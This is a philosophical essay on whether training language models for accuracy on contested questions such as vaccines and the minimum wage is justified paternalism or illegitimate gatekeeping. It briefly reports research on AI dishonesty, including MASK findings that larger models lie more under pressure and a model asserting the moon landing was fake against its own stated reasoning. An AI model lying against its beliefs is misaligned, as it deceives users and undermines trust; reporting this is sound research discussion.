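# Training AI models for accuracy on contested questions: justified paternalism or illegitimate gatekeeping?

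## How training for accuracy settles what a model says

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by processing a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models, and people ask them about medicine, law, history and politics. The companies that develop the models train them to answer accurately. Accuracy training means any training that rewards a model for statements someone has judged true and penalises it for statements someone has judged false.

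*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes how the British and Swedish data protection regulators, along with companies such as OpenAI and Google, treat accuracy as a main remedy for hallucination, the field's term for fluent but false output. In two serious cases, ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man who asked about himself that he had murdered his children, and Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a reimbursement after flying.

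The argument is about contested questions, on which experts, the public or both disagree, and not about errors of that sort, which nobody defends. Models are trained before the disagreement ends, so someone has to decide beforehand which answer counts as accurate. That decision affects everyone who later asks the question.

On one view, training a model for accuracy on contested questions is justified epistemic paternalism ("epistemic" means about knowledge and belief). Jackson, in *What's Epistemic About Epistemic Paternalism?*, considers several definitions and leans towards defining it as intentional and significant interference with someone's inquiry, without their consent, for their own epistemic good. A common example is a judge who keeps evidence from jurors because they would probably misread it. Critics call the same training illegitimate gatekeeping because they think the company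 has no right to control which claims reach an audience. Others object that the training wrongs people whose word or concepts it discounts, or hold that a model should lay out a dispute without ruling on it. The disagreement matters because people believe some claims on a chatbot's word. Philosophers call forming a belief this way testimony.

### Honesty, accuracy and calibration

Honesty is saying what one believes, and accuracy is saying what is true. A forecaster is calibrated when their confidence matches how often they are right, so about four in five of the things they call 80% likely happen.

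*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each item contains a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). The researchers ask a model about it several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent reply as the model's belief. They also record what the model says in a situation that favours a falsehood. The test counts a statement that differs from the belief as a lie, and a belief that differs from the known answer as inaccurate. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

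The researchers could score honesty by comparing what a model said on two occasions, but they needed an answer key to score accuracy. Calibration partly depends on accuracy. A model can express doubt without anyone settling the question, but to check whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, someone must mark a batch of them right or wrong. That marking is a judgment of accuracy, so an outside judge of truth is needed only to measure accuracy.

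A model can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration. In one OpenAI test reported in Particle News' *OpenAI says incentives drive AI hallucinations, calls for scoreboard overhaul*, GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, leaving 22% right. The older o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong, leaving 24% right. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini ahead, although it was wrong nearly three times as often. OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors and giving neutral credit for "I don't know".

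Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall across 41 topics without web access. A model can answer or abstain, and its score is its correct answers minus its incorrect ones. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its score hardly changed. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first on the recall part of the same test but 15th on avoiding wrong answers when it could have admitted ignorance.

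Anthropic tests honesty separately, with MASK. In that test, Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was fake when the operator's standing instructions steered it that way, even though it had identified the claim as false in its written reasoning.

Developers don't use these terms consistently. OpenAI's published rules for its models, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, have separate entries for not lying, expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual errors. But in Anthropic's card for an earlier model, as *Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises it, "truthfulness" means asserting only what one believes, which is honesty as defined above.

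In *Truthful AI*, an early and long treatment of how society might govern what AI systems assert, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued that training for honesty is not enough, though it may seem safer because nobody has to supply the correct answers. In their terms, a truthful system states only what is true, and an honest system states only what it believes. They doubted that anyone could reliably check the beliefs of an arbitrary system. They also noted that if training rewards a certain falsehood and demands honesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They therefore proposed comparing a system's statements with the world, whatever the system believes, which requires somebody to judge what is true.

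### From raw text to finished answer

The developer first trains the model to predict what comes next in web pages and other text. The resulting base model reproduces the patterns of its sources, including their mistakes. When Lin, Hilton and Evans (*TruthfulQA*, 2021) asked the largest version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

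Post-training is the later stage that shapes how the model answers. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps. First, paid raters rank several possible answers by some criterion. Second, where more than one rater has ranked the same answer, the company combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. The result is preference data, a record of which answers raters preferred. Third, the company uses this data to train a reward model, a second program that can score any answer. Fourth, it uses the scores to make the language model more likely to produce the kind of answers that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data.

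When the criterion is truth, the rater, a document or a program can supply the label, which is either "true" or "false", or "better supported" or "worse supported". The model composes its own answer when the user asks, and the answer leans towards whatever the labels favoured.

The laboratories' current documents briefly give the same outline. Anthropic trains on web text, public and private datasets, and text written by other models, then post-trains the model towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. Paid crowd workers help by selecting preferred answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that the November 2026 card for the next version made no meaningful change to this summary. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts more weight on reasoning. Reinforcement learning teaches the model to work through a long chain of thought before it replies, where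 it can apply the company's guidelines and policies. A written rule can therefore influence an answer while the model composes it, as well as earlier, through the raters.

Somebody's view of what is true affects this process at several points. Raters who check facts need reference sources, and whoever chooses the acceptable ones has settled many answers before the rating starts. The wording of the instructions can also change a conscientious rater's verdict on the same sentence. Coyne contrasts asking raters whether, given what they know, an output is true with asking them which output best fits company policy. The company also chooses the raters. It may test them against "gold" labels that its own designers wrote, and it must then decide whether to keep raters who repeatedly depart from those labels. Li and colleagues add that raters' subjective reactions affect the reward, so a soothing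 answer can beat a correct one.

Programs do part of the marking. Ren and colleagues use one language model to mark another's answers, and its labels matched the researchers' own in 86.4% of a 150-item check. To measure error rates on a large scale, a person or program has to judge every claim in the sample. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, for example, puts incorrect claims at 4.5% for GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 12.9% for the older GPT-4o.

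Written rules of conduct also shape what a model says. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains who writes them. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final wording. Truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. The company trains its models towards the Spec and tests them against it, but tries to keep the exact training recipe for any behaviour out of the document. The public can read in the Spec that a model should be truthful, but not how anyone graded a particular claim.

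### An early answer key

TruthfulQA shows how one group of researchers drew up such a key. It is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. *HalluLens* (2025) counts it among the most cited benchmarks for factuality. Its 817 questions, in 38 categories, are designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Lin and colleagues chose a strict standard, under which a claim is true if it describes the literal truth about the real world. Claims that are true only within a belief system or tradition, such as that Libras are friendly, count as false. They compared this standard to the one used for scientific articles or Wikipedia.

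Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote TruthfulQA's questions themselves, along with true and false reference answers and a supporting source for each set. They also marked the models' answers. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" passed. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions and a human participant on 94%. Larger models generally did worse because they had learned the misconceptions better, though Ren and colleagues report that the trend has since reversed in still larger models.

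The human participant answered 250 questions with internet access, and the authors marked 6% of the answers false. They treated that 6% both as the human error rate and as a sign of how often an independent person might disagree with the key. A second outsider, choosing between a true and a false reference answer on 100 questions, disagreed on 7%. The authors suspected that haste explained some of the disagreement, and they may well be right, but the test provides no way to distinguish a participant's mistake from a mistake in the key.

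The automatic judge also reflects the team's own verdicts. They trained a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers, and it then predicted their verdicts on answers from new models with 90–96% accuracy. That figure measures agreement with the team, which is probably a good enough standard for questions about mirrors and star signs.

### Three kinds of contested question

One TruthfulQA question is what cold weather tells us about global warming. GPT-3 answered that global warming is a hoax, which is false according to the benchmark's answer key. Climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the planet, but the question is still contested because part of the public does not accept this. As a rough test, Evans and colleagues suggest treating such a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly find it uncontroversial.

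The effect of a minimum wage on jobs fails that test because the people who have investigated it thoroughly disagree. Evans and colleagues use it as an example of a question that people confidently answer in contradictory ways without any of them making an obvious error. Labeling either answer "true" would mean guessing how the research will turn out.

The dispute over the death penalty is about values. Facts are relevant to it, such as whether executions deter murder and how often courts convict the innocent, but two people could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the state should execute anyone. No reference source can label an answer to that question true or false. A rater who has to say which of two answers is better will still pick one, and that choice will go into the preference data.

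Sorting questions into these kinds is itself a major decision. If the rule-writers treat the minimum wage as settled, they will count a cautious answer as an error, and if they treat experts as divided on human-caused warming, denial becomes a respectable minority view. Benchmarks can avoid the problem by leaving such questions out, as Ren and colleagues did when they excluded everything subjective or widely debated from MASK. A high accuracy score on MASK is therefore no evidence of how a model handles a contested question.

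### The minimum wage, step by step

If a user asks a base model whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, the reply depends heavily on the wording. The model's training text includes writing by economists on both sides, along with campaign leaflets and newspaper columns. A question in the style of a trade-union newsletter is likely to get the opposite answer to one in the style of an employers' lobby.

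In post-training, a rater compares two candidate answers. A pair from Evans and colleagues can serve as an example. One is direct: "Having a high minimum wage does not reduce employment." The other is more cautious: such laws do not seem to reduce employment much in most places, but many people interpret the evidence differently. The direct answer may win if the instructions favour directness, and the cautious one should win if they penalise overconfidence. But both lean towards the view that high minimum wages do little to reduce employment. The rater never sees an answer with the opposite view, so the winning answer will have this lean either way.

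A careful rater will look the matter up. One literature review finds little effect and another finds a clear loss of jobs, but the list of acceptable sources may include only one of them. If three raters judge the pair and two prefer the flat answer, a majority vote produces a single label in its favour and discards the third rater's doubt. The company could instead record that two thirds of the raters preferred it, which Coyne treats as a separate design choice.

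The reward model learns from that record and many others like it, so it has access only to what raters preferred, not to the labour market itself. It then scores answers that no rater saw, perhaps about rent control or tariffs, and may apply the same preference to them. Training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. A written rule in favour of objectivity may counter this by making the model more cautious, if whoever applies the rule considers the question open.

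A tester cannot mark the flat answer correct or incorrect without an answer key, which economists cannot supply. The cautious answer may get no mark at all, because under MASK's rules a noncommittal phrase such as "some people say" does not count as affirming or denying the proposition. The user reads an even-toned paragraph that does not show that a rater dissented, that a candidate answer was missing, or which sources were listed.

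### Who judges

Evans and colleagues suggested that when evaluators cannot settle a question, they should count overconfident statements as violations and accept suitably hedged ones. A system could even give its view that the Earth is flat, as long as it added that almost every scientist disagrees. The researchers also noted that a model limited to easily verified claims would still be useful on the minimum wage, because it could report surveys of economists and summarise the arguments. But it might cherry-pick, and users would have to ask follow-up questions. Users might also come to ignore constant caveats as they do terms of service, and hedging alone would not protect some of them from skilled deception.

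They worried more about the judge's own position, because a central institution that sets the standard for true speech reminded them of the Ministry of Truth in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a politicised field, they argued, someone could appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI. A slanted verdict could then last for a long time, because early rulings become precedents or because the institution relies on AI systems that it has certified as truthful. The minimum wage is especially exposed to this, because the evidence is ambiguous and powerful interests care about the result. Evolution is less exposed because, although it attracts similar pressure, the evidence is not ambiguous.

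As protections, they suggested grounding rulings in evidence rather than precedent, keeping rulings open to revision, and having several evaluating bodies or a decentralised one modelled on Wikipedia. They conceded that having more bodies makes it more likely that some group captures at least one. These proposals were for institutions that did not yet exist and that would check companies' systems from outside. In the training path described above, the company that builds the model also writes its rules, hires its raters and chooses the labels used to check the raters' work.

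## The case that accuracy training is justified epistemic paternalism

A company that trains a model for accuracy controls which claims reach an audience, as courts, schools and broadcasters did long before chatbots existed. The defence of this practice began with those institutions, in the American philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1991 article *Epistemic Paternalism: Communication Control in Law and Society*. In *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, Pritchard (2013) still called Goldman's article the only substantive discussion of the subject.

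Goldman argued against the rule, quoted in Joshi's *Science communication paternalism and spillovers* (2025), that someone who controls the evidence another person will use should, "from a purely epistemic point of view", hand over everything relevant that is easy to provide. American courts regularly break this rule. The Federal Rules of Evidence allow, and sometimes require, judges to keep a defendant's past crimes, a withdrawn guilty plea or hearsay from the jury, even though such evidence can be true and relevant. A burglary conviction from ten years ago may make a new burglary charge slightly more likely to be right. But a juror who treats it as near-proof can end up further from the truth than one who never heard of it, so withholding such evidence may lead juries to more correct verdicts.

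Goldman found similar reasoning elsewhere. Jackson lists examples from the article: health teachers don't give equal time to drug pushers, regulators stop deceptive advertising, and news organisations choose which stories to run and how to tell them. Leaving creationism out of school lessons may be another example, though Goldman admitted that the American constitution provides separate reasons for doing so.

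Joly Chock and Matheson point out in *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* that advertising law keeps falsehoods from buyers, while the rules of evidence keep truths from jurors. Withholding a truth is harder to defend than withholding a falsehood. Accuracy training mostly resembles advertising law, provided the truth labels are right. It becomes more like the rules of evidence if a company teaches a model to leave out true statements that are easy to misread, such as that the first signs of autism often appear at about the age when children receive certain vaccines.

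Goldman approved of only some such controls, judging each by whether it leaves people with more true beliefs and fewer false ones. He wrote that this depends on who the controller is, who wants to speak, how the controller chooses among speakers or messages, what the audience is like, and whether other channels cover the topic. In accuracy training, the controller is the company, with its rule-writers and raters. The would-be speakers are the people whose writing went into the training text, and much of the criterion for choosing among them comes from the raters' instructions. The audience is anyone with an internet connection. There are many other channels, and a user, unlike a juror, may look the question up afterwards. That limits both the damage from wrong labels and the benefit from right ones.

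Goldman also set a standard for the controller, writing that to justify any particular case "we must have grounds for taking the agent to be an expert" (quoted in Croce, 2018, *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*). Croce doubts that expertise is enough. An expert in Goldman's sense has true answers to the main questions of a field, or can find them, which is a researcher's skill. Someone who interferes with other people's inquiry also has to judge what will help them, and an immunologist may not know which answer would help a frightened parent. The problem is different for AI companies, which borrow their expertise on vaccines or labour markets from the sources they accept. They know a good deal about which answers people like, but that doesn't show whether those answers improved anyone's beliefs.

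### Ahlstrom-Vij's two conditions

Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij later wrote a book-length defence. One chapter, *Justifying Epistemic Paternalism* (2013), looks for the conditions under which such interference would be right. His defence starts from the premise that people have predictable biases and too much confidence in their own judgment, so they can't always correct themselves. For example, a health department might require doctors to base their diagnoses on a statistical model because doctors tend to overrate their own abilities.

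Ahlstrom-Vij holds that an interference is justified if it meets two conditions. Under the alignment condition, non-epistemic reasons, such as moral or practical ones, must either favour the interference too or have no bearing on it, so that nobody has to weigh truth against kindness, for example. Under the burden-of-proof condition, those interfering must be able to show from the available evidence that everyone affected will very probably benefit, compared with the relevant alternatives.

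Joly Chock and Matheson think the jury rules pass both tests. A fair trial and a correct verdict require the same action from the judge, and psychological research on common errors makes it reasonable to expect jurors to misread the excluded evidence. They add that passing both tests is sufficient to justify an interference, but not necessary, because one that helps nearly everyone, but not quite everyone, might still be right.

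The case for accuracy training depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. Goldman and Ahlstrom-Vij count true beliefs gained and false ones avoided. Pritchard considers this too narrow, because knowledge may be worth more to a person than a belief that merely happens to be true. Someone who can repeat a chatbot's correct sentence about vaccines has gained a true belief, but they would gain more if they could also explain how researchers found out. A company that aims only for correct sentences may never notice whether its users can do this.

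### Autonomy and the supply of reasons

The most common objection is that people have a right to run their own inquiries. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock imagines someone who secretly plays physics lectures to a sleeping person. The sleeper learns some quantum mechanics, which has no bearing on their life, and Bullock thinks they could rightly complain even if they had wanted to learn the subject. She argues from such cases that if better beliefs matter because they improve people's lives, epistemic paternalism is just ordinary paternalism and needs the same justification, but if they matter only for their own sake, their value is too small to outweigh a person's sovereignty over their own mind.

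A defender of accuracy training can accept that it is ordinary paternalism in the case of vaccines. False beliefs about vaccines lead some parents to leave their children unprotected against measles, and preventing that is a good reason to correct those beliefs. But this justification rests on health rather than on accuracy as such, so it doesn't extend to questions where a true belief does nobody much good.

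*Epistemic Paternalism* (Bernal and Axtell, 2020) reports Ahlstrom-Vij's reply that such practices exist to make informed belief easier. He was answering Thomas Scanlon, whose defence of autonomy mainly concerned governments that restrict what citizens may say. A company that controls its own product's output is in a different position. Croce also cites Pritchard's suggestion that a small loss of autonomy now may bring more of it later. For example, a user who learns from one answer how to read a vaccine study is better able to judge the next claim without help.

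Neil Levy goes further and denies that shaping what people hear must bypass their reasoning. He writes about nudges, which change how a choice appears without removing any option, as when a canteen puts the healthier food at eye level. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy (2019) argues that a well-designed nudge presents a reason to a part of the mind that exists to respond to reasons of that kind, though critics and supporters both tend to assume that nudges bypass reason. If a hospital leaflet lists one treatment first, for instance, a patient may sensibly take this as a sign that doctors favour it. Levy concludes that refusing to nudge, rather than nudging, is what threatens autonomy, because it withholds good reasons. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he defends in particular what he calls nudges to reason, which make people more responsive to genuine evidence.

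A chatbot has to start somewhere and adopt some tone, so it can't avoid giving cues of this sort. Jackson doubts that epistemic paternalism is often right once moral reasons count too, but makes an exception for such unavoidable choices. If a model opens with the large studies that found no link between vaccines and autism, and states the result confidently, a reader can reasonably take the order and the confidence as signs of strong evidence.

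But confidence is a good reason only when it follows the evidence, and training can make a model sound just as firm about the minimum wage. Levy's argument also doesn't justify training a model to omit counterarguments, since readers can't respond to a reason they never see.

Part of the disagreement is about what autonomy means. *Epistemic Paternalism and Political Normative Epistemology* (Pang, 2024) follows David Godden in separating self-reliance, where people depend only on their own reasoning, from self-rule, where they decide for themselves whom to rely on and how much. Almost nobody is self-reliant about vaccine safety, because almost nobody can run the studies. A person who asks a chatbot exercises self-rule only to the extent that they know what sort of source they have chosen.

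### Vaccines and autism

Suppose a company trains a model to say that vaccines do not cause autism. Researchers have compared very large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found no higher rate of autism among the vaccinated. Specialists overwhelmingly accept this conclusion but part of the public doesn't, so the question is contested in the same way as human-caused global warming.

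The alignment condition looks easy to meet. Parents who believe the true answer are better placed to protect their children, so the same training promotes both health and true belief. The main beneficiary may be a child who has never used a chatbot. Similarly, in the example Pritchard takes from Goldman, the rules of evidence mainly protect the defendant rather than the jurors.

Some reasons count against the training. A mother who has blamed a vaccine for her son's autism for years may find an accurate answer cruel, and may mostly want someone to hear her out. On a strict reading, any such reason breaks the alignment. Croce notes that Ahlstrom-Vij recognises this difficulty and so doesn't treat alignment as necessary, since a weak reason against interfering may not outweigh strong reasons in favour. The mother's distress is serious, but it is a weak reason to give her a false answer, partly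 because a model can be kind and accurate in the same reply.

To meet the burden-of-proof condition, the company must be able to show that users will very probably end up with better beliefs than they would if it built the model another way. Showing that the model's answers are true isn't enough. A model trained for accuracy would easily do better than the base model, which would tend to give an anti-vaccine answer to a question written in the style of an anti-vaccine forum. If the company instead trained the model to list arguments on both sides without a verdict, many readers would conclude that the evidence is evenly split. A clear answer with reasons looks better than either.

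The requirement that everyone benefit is harder to meet. Some people who distrust the company may harden their view when its chatbot contradicts them, or leave for a source that agrees with them. Experiments on changing beliefs could measure how many do so. A correction may also affect what people believe about other matters, the spillovers in Joshi's title. On a strict reading, the company can't meet the condition. But Joly Chock and Matheson allow that an interference may be justified when it overwhelmingly benefits the people affected, even if it clearly won't benefit some of them. Training on vaccines and autism probably meets that standard, and few contested questions offer a stronger case.

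### Taking a side on the minimum wage

Suppose the company trains the model to say that a higher minimum wage does not reduce employment. The company may sincerely believe this, but good economists disagree about it.

The company doesn't meet the burden-of-proof condition, because the available evidence doesn't make it highly likely that users would end up with a true belief. The condition concerns what the company can show beforehand, so it would still be unmet if the company turned out to be right. A better alternative is a model that reports how economists' findings differ, which can give users a true belief about the state of the research whatever the effect on jobs turns out to be.

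Alignment is doubtful too. A low-paid worker, a café owner and a job-seeker have different stakes in the policy, and all of them may vote on it. That gives the company a moral reason not to push them all towards one answer. The reason is much weaker with vaccines, where the truth serves nearly everyone's interests. The company may also have its own stake in the policy, as an employer or a supplier to employers.

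Narrower claims within the same dispute could still pass. There might be strong evidence that a modest minimum wage rise in one region eliminated few jobs, and hardly anyone doubts that a minimum wage of several times the average wage would eliminate a great many. A company therefore has to justify each truth label about the minimum wage separately.

### Whether accuracy training is paternalism at all

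The argument so far assumes that accuracy training interferes with someone. Jackson finds Goldman's definition too narrow because it covers only withholding evidence. A teacher can also interfere by supplying unwanted facts, choosing the order of the evidence, or stressing a theory's simplicity without mentioning how much its rival explains. A company can do any of these by rewarding some answers over others.

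But Jackson also describes a student who finds a philosophy book in the library and reads it. The author wrote the book without the student's agreement, but this wasn't paternalistic because the student chose to read it. A chatbot user seems to be in a similar position. They typed the question, can close the window and look elsewhere, and may have accepted terms of service when they signed up. If they wanted an accurate answer and got one, the company has done what they asked.

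The comparison is weaker when we consider what the user agreed to. Jackson raises this question about consent in general and leaves it open. The user agreed to receive an answer, but didn't choose the truth labels and can't see which candidate answers were rejected or which arguments the model would have given without the training. A library reader, by contrast, can see the author's name and may find a book on the same shelf that disagrees.

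Jurors are also in a better position to consent than chatbot users are. Bernal and Axtell observe that people who accept the role of juror also accept that the court will withhold some information from them. The rules of evidence are public, Congress passed them, and lawyers on both sides can argue in front of a judge about how to apply them. Chatbot users can't see how a rater graded a sentence about vaccines.

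Asking users for their opinion wouldn't solve this. Ahlstrom-Vij defines epistemic paternalism as interference without consultation. Jackson replaces consultation with consent, because it's possible to consult people, hear them object and go ahead anyway. A company that surveyed its users and then ignored the results would be acting paternalistically by Jackson's definition but not by Ahlstrom-Vij's.

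Motives raise a separate difficulty. Jackson argues that epistemic paternalism hardly ever happens if it requires acting only for the other person's epistemic good. Even the judge doesn't qualify, since judges mainly want to see the guilty convicted and the innocent go free. If mixed motives are enough, it is hard to distinguish epistemic paternalism from the ordinary kind. An AI company's motives are mixed, because accurate answers also attract customers and help it avoid lawsuits.

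Accuracy training seems best treated as a service to users who want the best-supported answer, and as paternalism towards users who want something else. A father might ask for the strongest case that a vaccine harmed his daughter and get a correction instead. Most people who ask about vaccines probably want to know whether vaccines are safe, but the company that trained the model owes the father a justification that it doesn't owe those people.

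### A fixed minimum for every user

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Google researchers Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that models should openly override users' preferences in a few cases. They consider a user who wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. A model that served only that wish might explain the theory's logic, proponents and supposed evidence thoroughly and without judgment, which risks making the theory look respectable. The researchers suggest that all models could protect a "non-negotiable set of societal epistemic interests" whatever the user prefers. Above that minimum, a model would by default add wider context but leave the user in control.

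The minimum is lower than the phrase suggests. Their examples are refusing to generate content that incites violence or poses a clear and immediate risk to public health. The claim that vaccines cause autism might qualify during a measles outbreak, but at other times the danger is less immediate. The flat-Earth enthusiast would presumably get the tour, with a reminder that the Earth is round. The proposal would not justify training a model to take a firm side on the minimum wage. Because the user keeps control of almost everything, the autonomy objection is much weaker here than against a model that always asserts its own verdict.

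Marchal and colleagues concede that society has no single set of epistemic goals. People disagree about how far free speech should extend, and standards of evidence and authority differ between cultures. One possible shared goal is to protect a common stock of verifiable knowledge, a public good that democracies need. This gives a company a reason to correct the father even if he gains nothing from it. But overriding one user's wishes for everybody's sake isn't, strictly speaking, paternalism, because the company isn't acting for that user's own good. Ahlstrom-Vij's conditions concern benefits to the people affected, so they would apply only if the wider public counted among those people.

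### How reliable the trainer must be

All these defences assume that the trainer is right more often than users would be without the training. How much more often depends on how firmly the model speaks. Suppose, as an illustration, that a user has no idea whether a claim is true and gives it a 50% chance. The model asserts it, and the user moves to 95%. A common measure of a belief's error is the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, with a true claim counting as 1 and a false one as 0. At 50% the error is 0.25 either way. At 95% it is 0.0025 if the claim is true and 0.9025 if it is false. If *p* is the chance that the trainer's label is right, the user's expected error falls only when

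0.0025*p* + 0.9025(1 − *p*) < 0.25, which means *p* > 0.725.

With a *p* of 0.99, which seems reasonable for vaccines and autism, the expected error drops from 0.25 to about 0.01. With a *p* of 0.6, which might be fair for one side of the minimum-wage dispute, it rises to about 0.36, and the user would have done better not to ask. If the model moved the user only to 60%, the error would fall slightly, to 0.24. So a trainer with modest knowledge can still help people, as long as the model doesn't express more confidence than the trainer's knowledge justifies.

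A good overall record doesn't show that a trainer is reliable enough on contested questions. The trainer could be right on 98% of all the questions people ask, most of which nobody disputes, and still do no better than chance on the contested ones. The defence needs evidence about contested questions in particular, which is hard to get because people who disagree about the answers will also disagree about which answers to score as correct.

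The company must also be good at telling different kinds of question apart. Marchal and colleagues want models to recognise a firm scientific consensus despite vocal fringe debates, and to explain why a real debate exists, such as a lack of data or differing interpretations of it. They report that current models often confuse established fact, inference, opinion and speculation. If a company's rule-writers make the same mistake, its raters could follow the rules perfectly and still mislead people.

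A wrong label in a popular model can also give a million people the same mistake. If they looked into the question separately, they would make many different mistakes, and some would notice each other's. Marchal and colleagues warn of "monocultures", in which most people rely on models with overlapping training data and similar objectives. The alternative channels on Goldman's list would then help less than they seem to, because a user who checked one chatbot against another might get the same error from both.

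Marchal and colleagues propose that a model should be able to show what evidence it relied on, how it weighed conflicting findings and what would prove its conclusion wrong, so that errors are easier to catch. A model can already cite the studies on vaccines. They note that its account of its own reasoning is less reliable, because it may be a plausible story produced after the fact.

Companies could also measure the benefit directly, much as psychologists can run mock trials with and without a piece of excluded evidence and compare the verdicts. A company could give some volunteers the usual model and others a version trained without a particular set of labels, then test what both groups believe and understand a month later. If the group with the usual model did better, that would be the kind of evidence the burden-of-proof condition requires. The evidence would be more credible if someone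 else ran the test, because the company gains from a good result.

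## The case that accuracy training is illegitimate gatekeeping

Even if an experiment showed that accuracy training improves people's beliefs, critics could still object that being right about a question doesn't give a company the right to settle it for everyone else. According to *On Epistemic Domination* (2025), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, anyone who can control the flow of evidence has substantial power over what other people believe. Critics also doubt that companies know enough to use this power well. Both objections owe a lot to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), probably the best-known defence of free discussion.

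### Which of Mill's arguments apply to a chatbot

Mill argued that nobody should suppress an opinion, even if everyone but one person rejects it. His first reason was that the opinion may be true, and people who suppress it act as if they couldn't be mistaken. Mill accepted that we all have to act on beliefs that might be wrong. But he thought we should trust a belief only when critics have had every chance to refute it and have failed. In his view, even Newton's physics would deserve less trust if nobody were allowed to question it.

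He also argued that a mistaken opinion often contains some truth that the accepted one lacks. Even when the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear anyone challenge it hold it as a prejudice, without knowing the reasons for it. In time they may also forget what it means, and repeat words that no longer affect how they live.

Mill was writing about silencing by law or social pressure. A chatbot that says vaccines are safe silences nobody, since anti-vaccine campaigners can still publish and users can still read them. So the argument from fallibility doesn't rule out all accuracy training. But Mill also objected to settling a question for other people without letting them hear the opposing arguments. A model that leaves out contrary evidence comes close to doing this when the user consults no other source. The argument also applies to the truth labels used in training. By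 Mill's standard, a company can be confident in its labels only if outsiders are free to challenge them, and outsiders rarely see them.

The argument from partial truth is strongest where experts disagree, as on the minimum wage. Mill thought the minority's view on open political questions deserves extra encouragement, because it probably represents interests that the majority neglects. A company that combines its raters' judgments by majority vote instead discards the minority's judgments.

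Mill's argument about reasons applies even when no one is silenced, and it covers anyone who can repeat a chatbot's correct sentence about vaccines but can't defend it. He wouldn't have been satisfied if the model added a paragraph of objections, because he thought people need to hear objections from those who actually believe them. He made an exception for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. He also expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as knowledge improved, and hoped teachers would find a way to keep the difficulties vivid once real opponents had gone. A chatbot that argues the other side on request might do this, but only for users who think to ask.

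### Spillovers into other beliefs

Mill thought people had a right to hear the other side. In *Science communication paternalism and spillovers*, Joshi sets such rights aside and asks whether withholding evidence improves people's beliefs. He starts from the principle that a rational person believes what their total evidence supports. Two facts can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone, so the effect of withholding one depends on what else the person knows.

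In his example, a murder mystery, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green. Wadsworth's fingerprints were on the weapon, he had no alibi, and Green was about to report him for insurance fraud. Mustard also knows that someone saw Scarlett leave the mansion that evening. He wants to convince Peacock, who knows about Scarlett's bitter divorce from Green and might make too much of it, so he doesn't mention that Scarlett was there. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it.

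But Peacock also knows, as Mustard doesn't, that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts. If Mustard had told her about Scarlett's departure, she would have realised that Scarlett was part of the fraud. So although he gave her one true belief, he prevented her from forming another. Joshi calls this an epistemic spillover, by analogy with a factory whose waste harms people downstream. He adds that if Peacock's ignorance leads to the conviction of an innocent person, Mustard is partly responsible.

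Mustard was right about the murder, but he also needed to know what else Peacock knew and which other questions the missing fact could help answer. An AI company that withholds a fact would need to know the same things about every user of its model. Users tell a chatbot more about themselves than they tell a broadcaster, but a one-line question reveals very little.

Expertise doesn't solve the problem, because experts' fields are narrow and policy questions cut across them. An immunologist might withhold a fact that people tend to misread as evidence against vaccines. The same fact could matter to a debate about compensation for side effects, which involves law and economics. If the immunologist ignores that debate, people may end up with worse beliefs about it, but considering it would require the immunologist to make judgments outside immunology. Joshi mentions the chemist Linus Pauling,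 a Nobel laureate who went outside his field and wrongly promoted high doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer.

Joshi suggests Covid-19 as a possible real case. Experts were less than open with the public in order to convince people that the disease was serious, which it was. This may also have led people to accept long closures of primary schools, which he thinks, citing later work, may have done more harm than good. He acknowledges that other interpretations are plausible.

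One objection is that spillovers can also be good. Joshi replies that people are usually fairly competent at seeing where evidence points, so taking evidence away will usually make their other beliefs worse. This seems right in general, but less so for a subject such as vaccine statistics, where someone who misreads one figure may well misread related ones.

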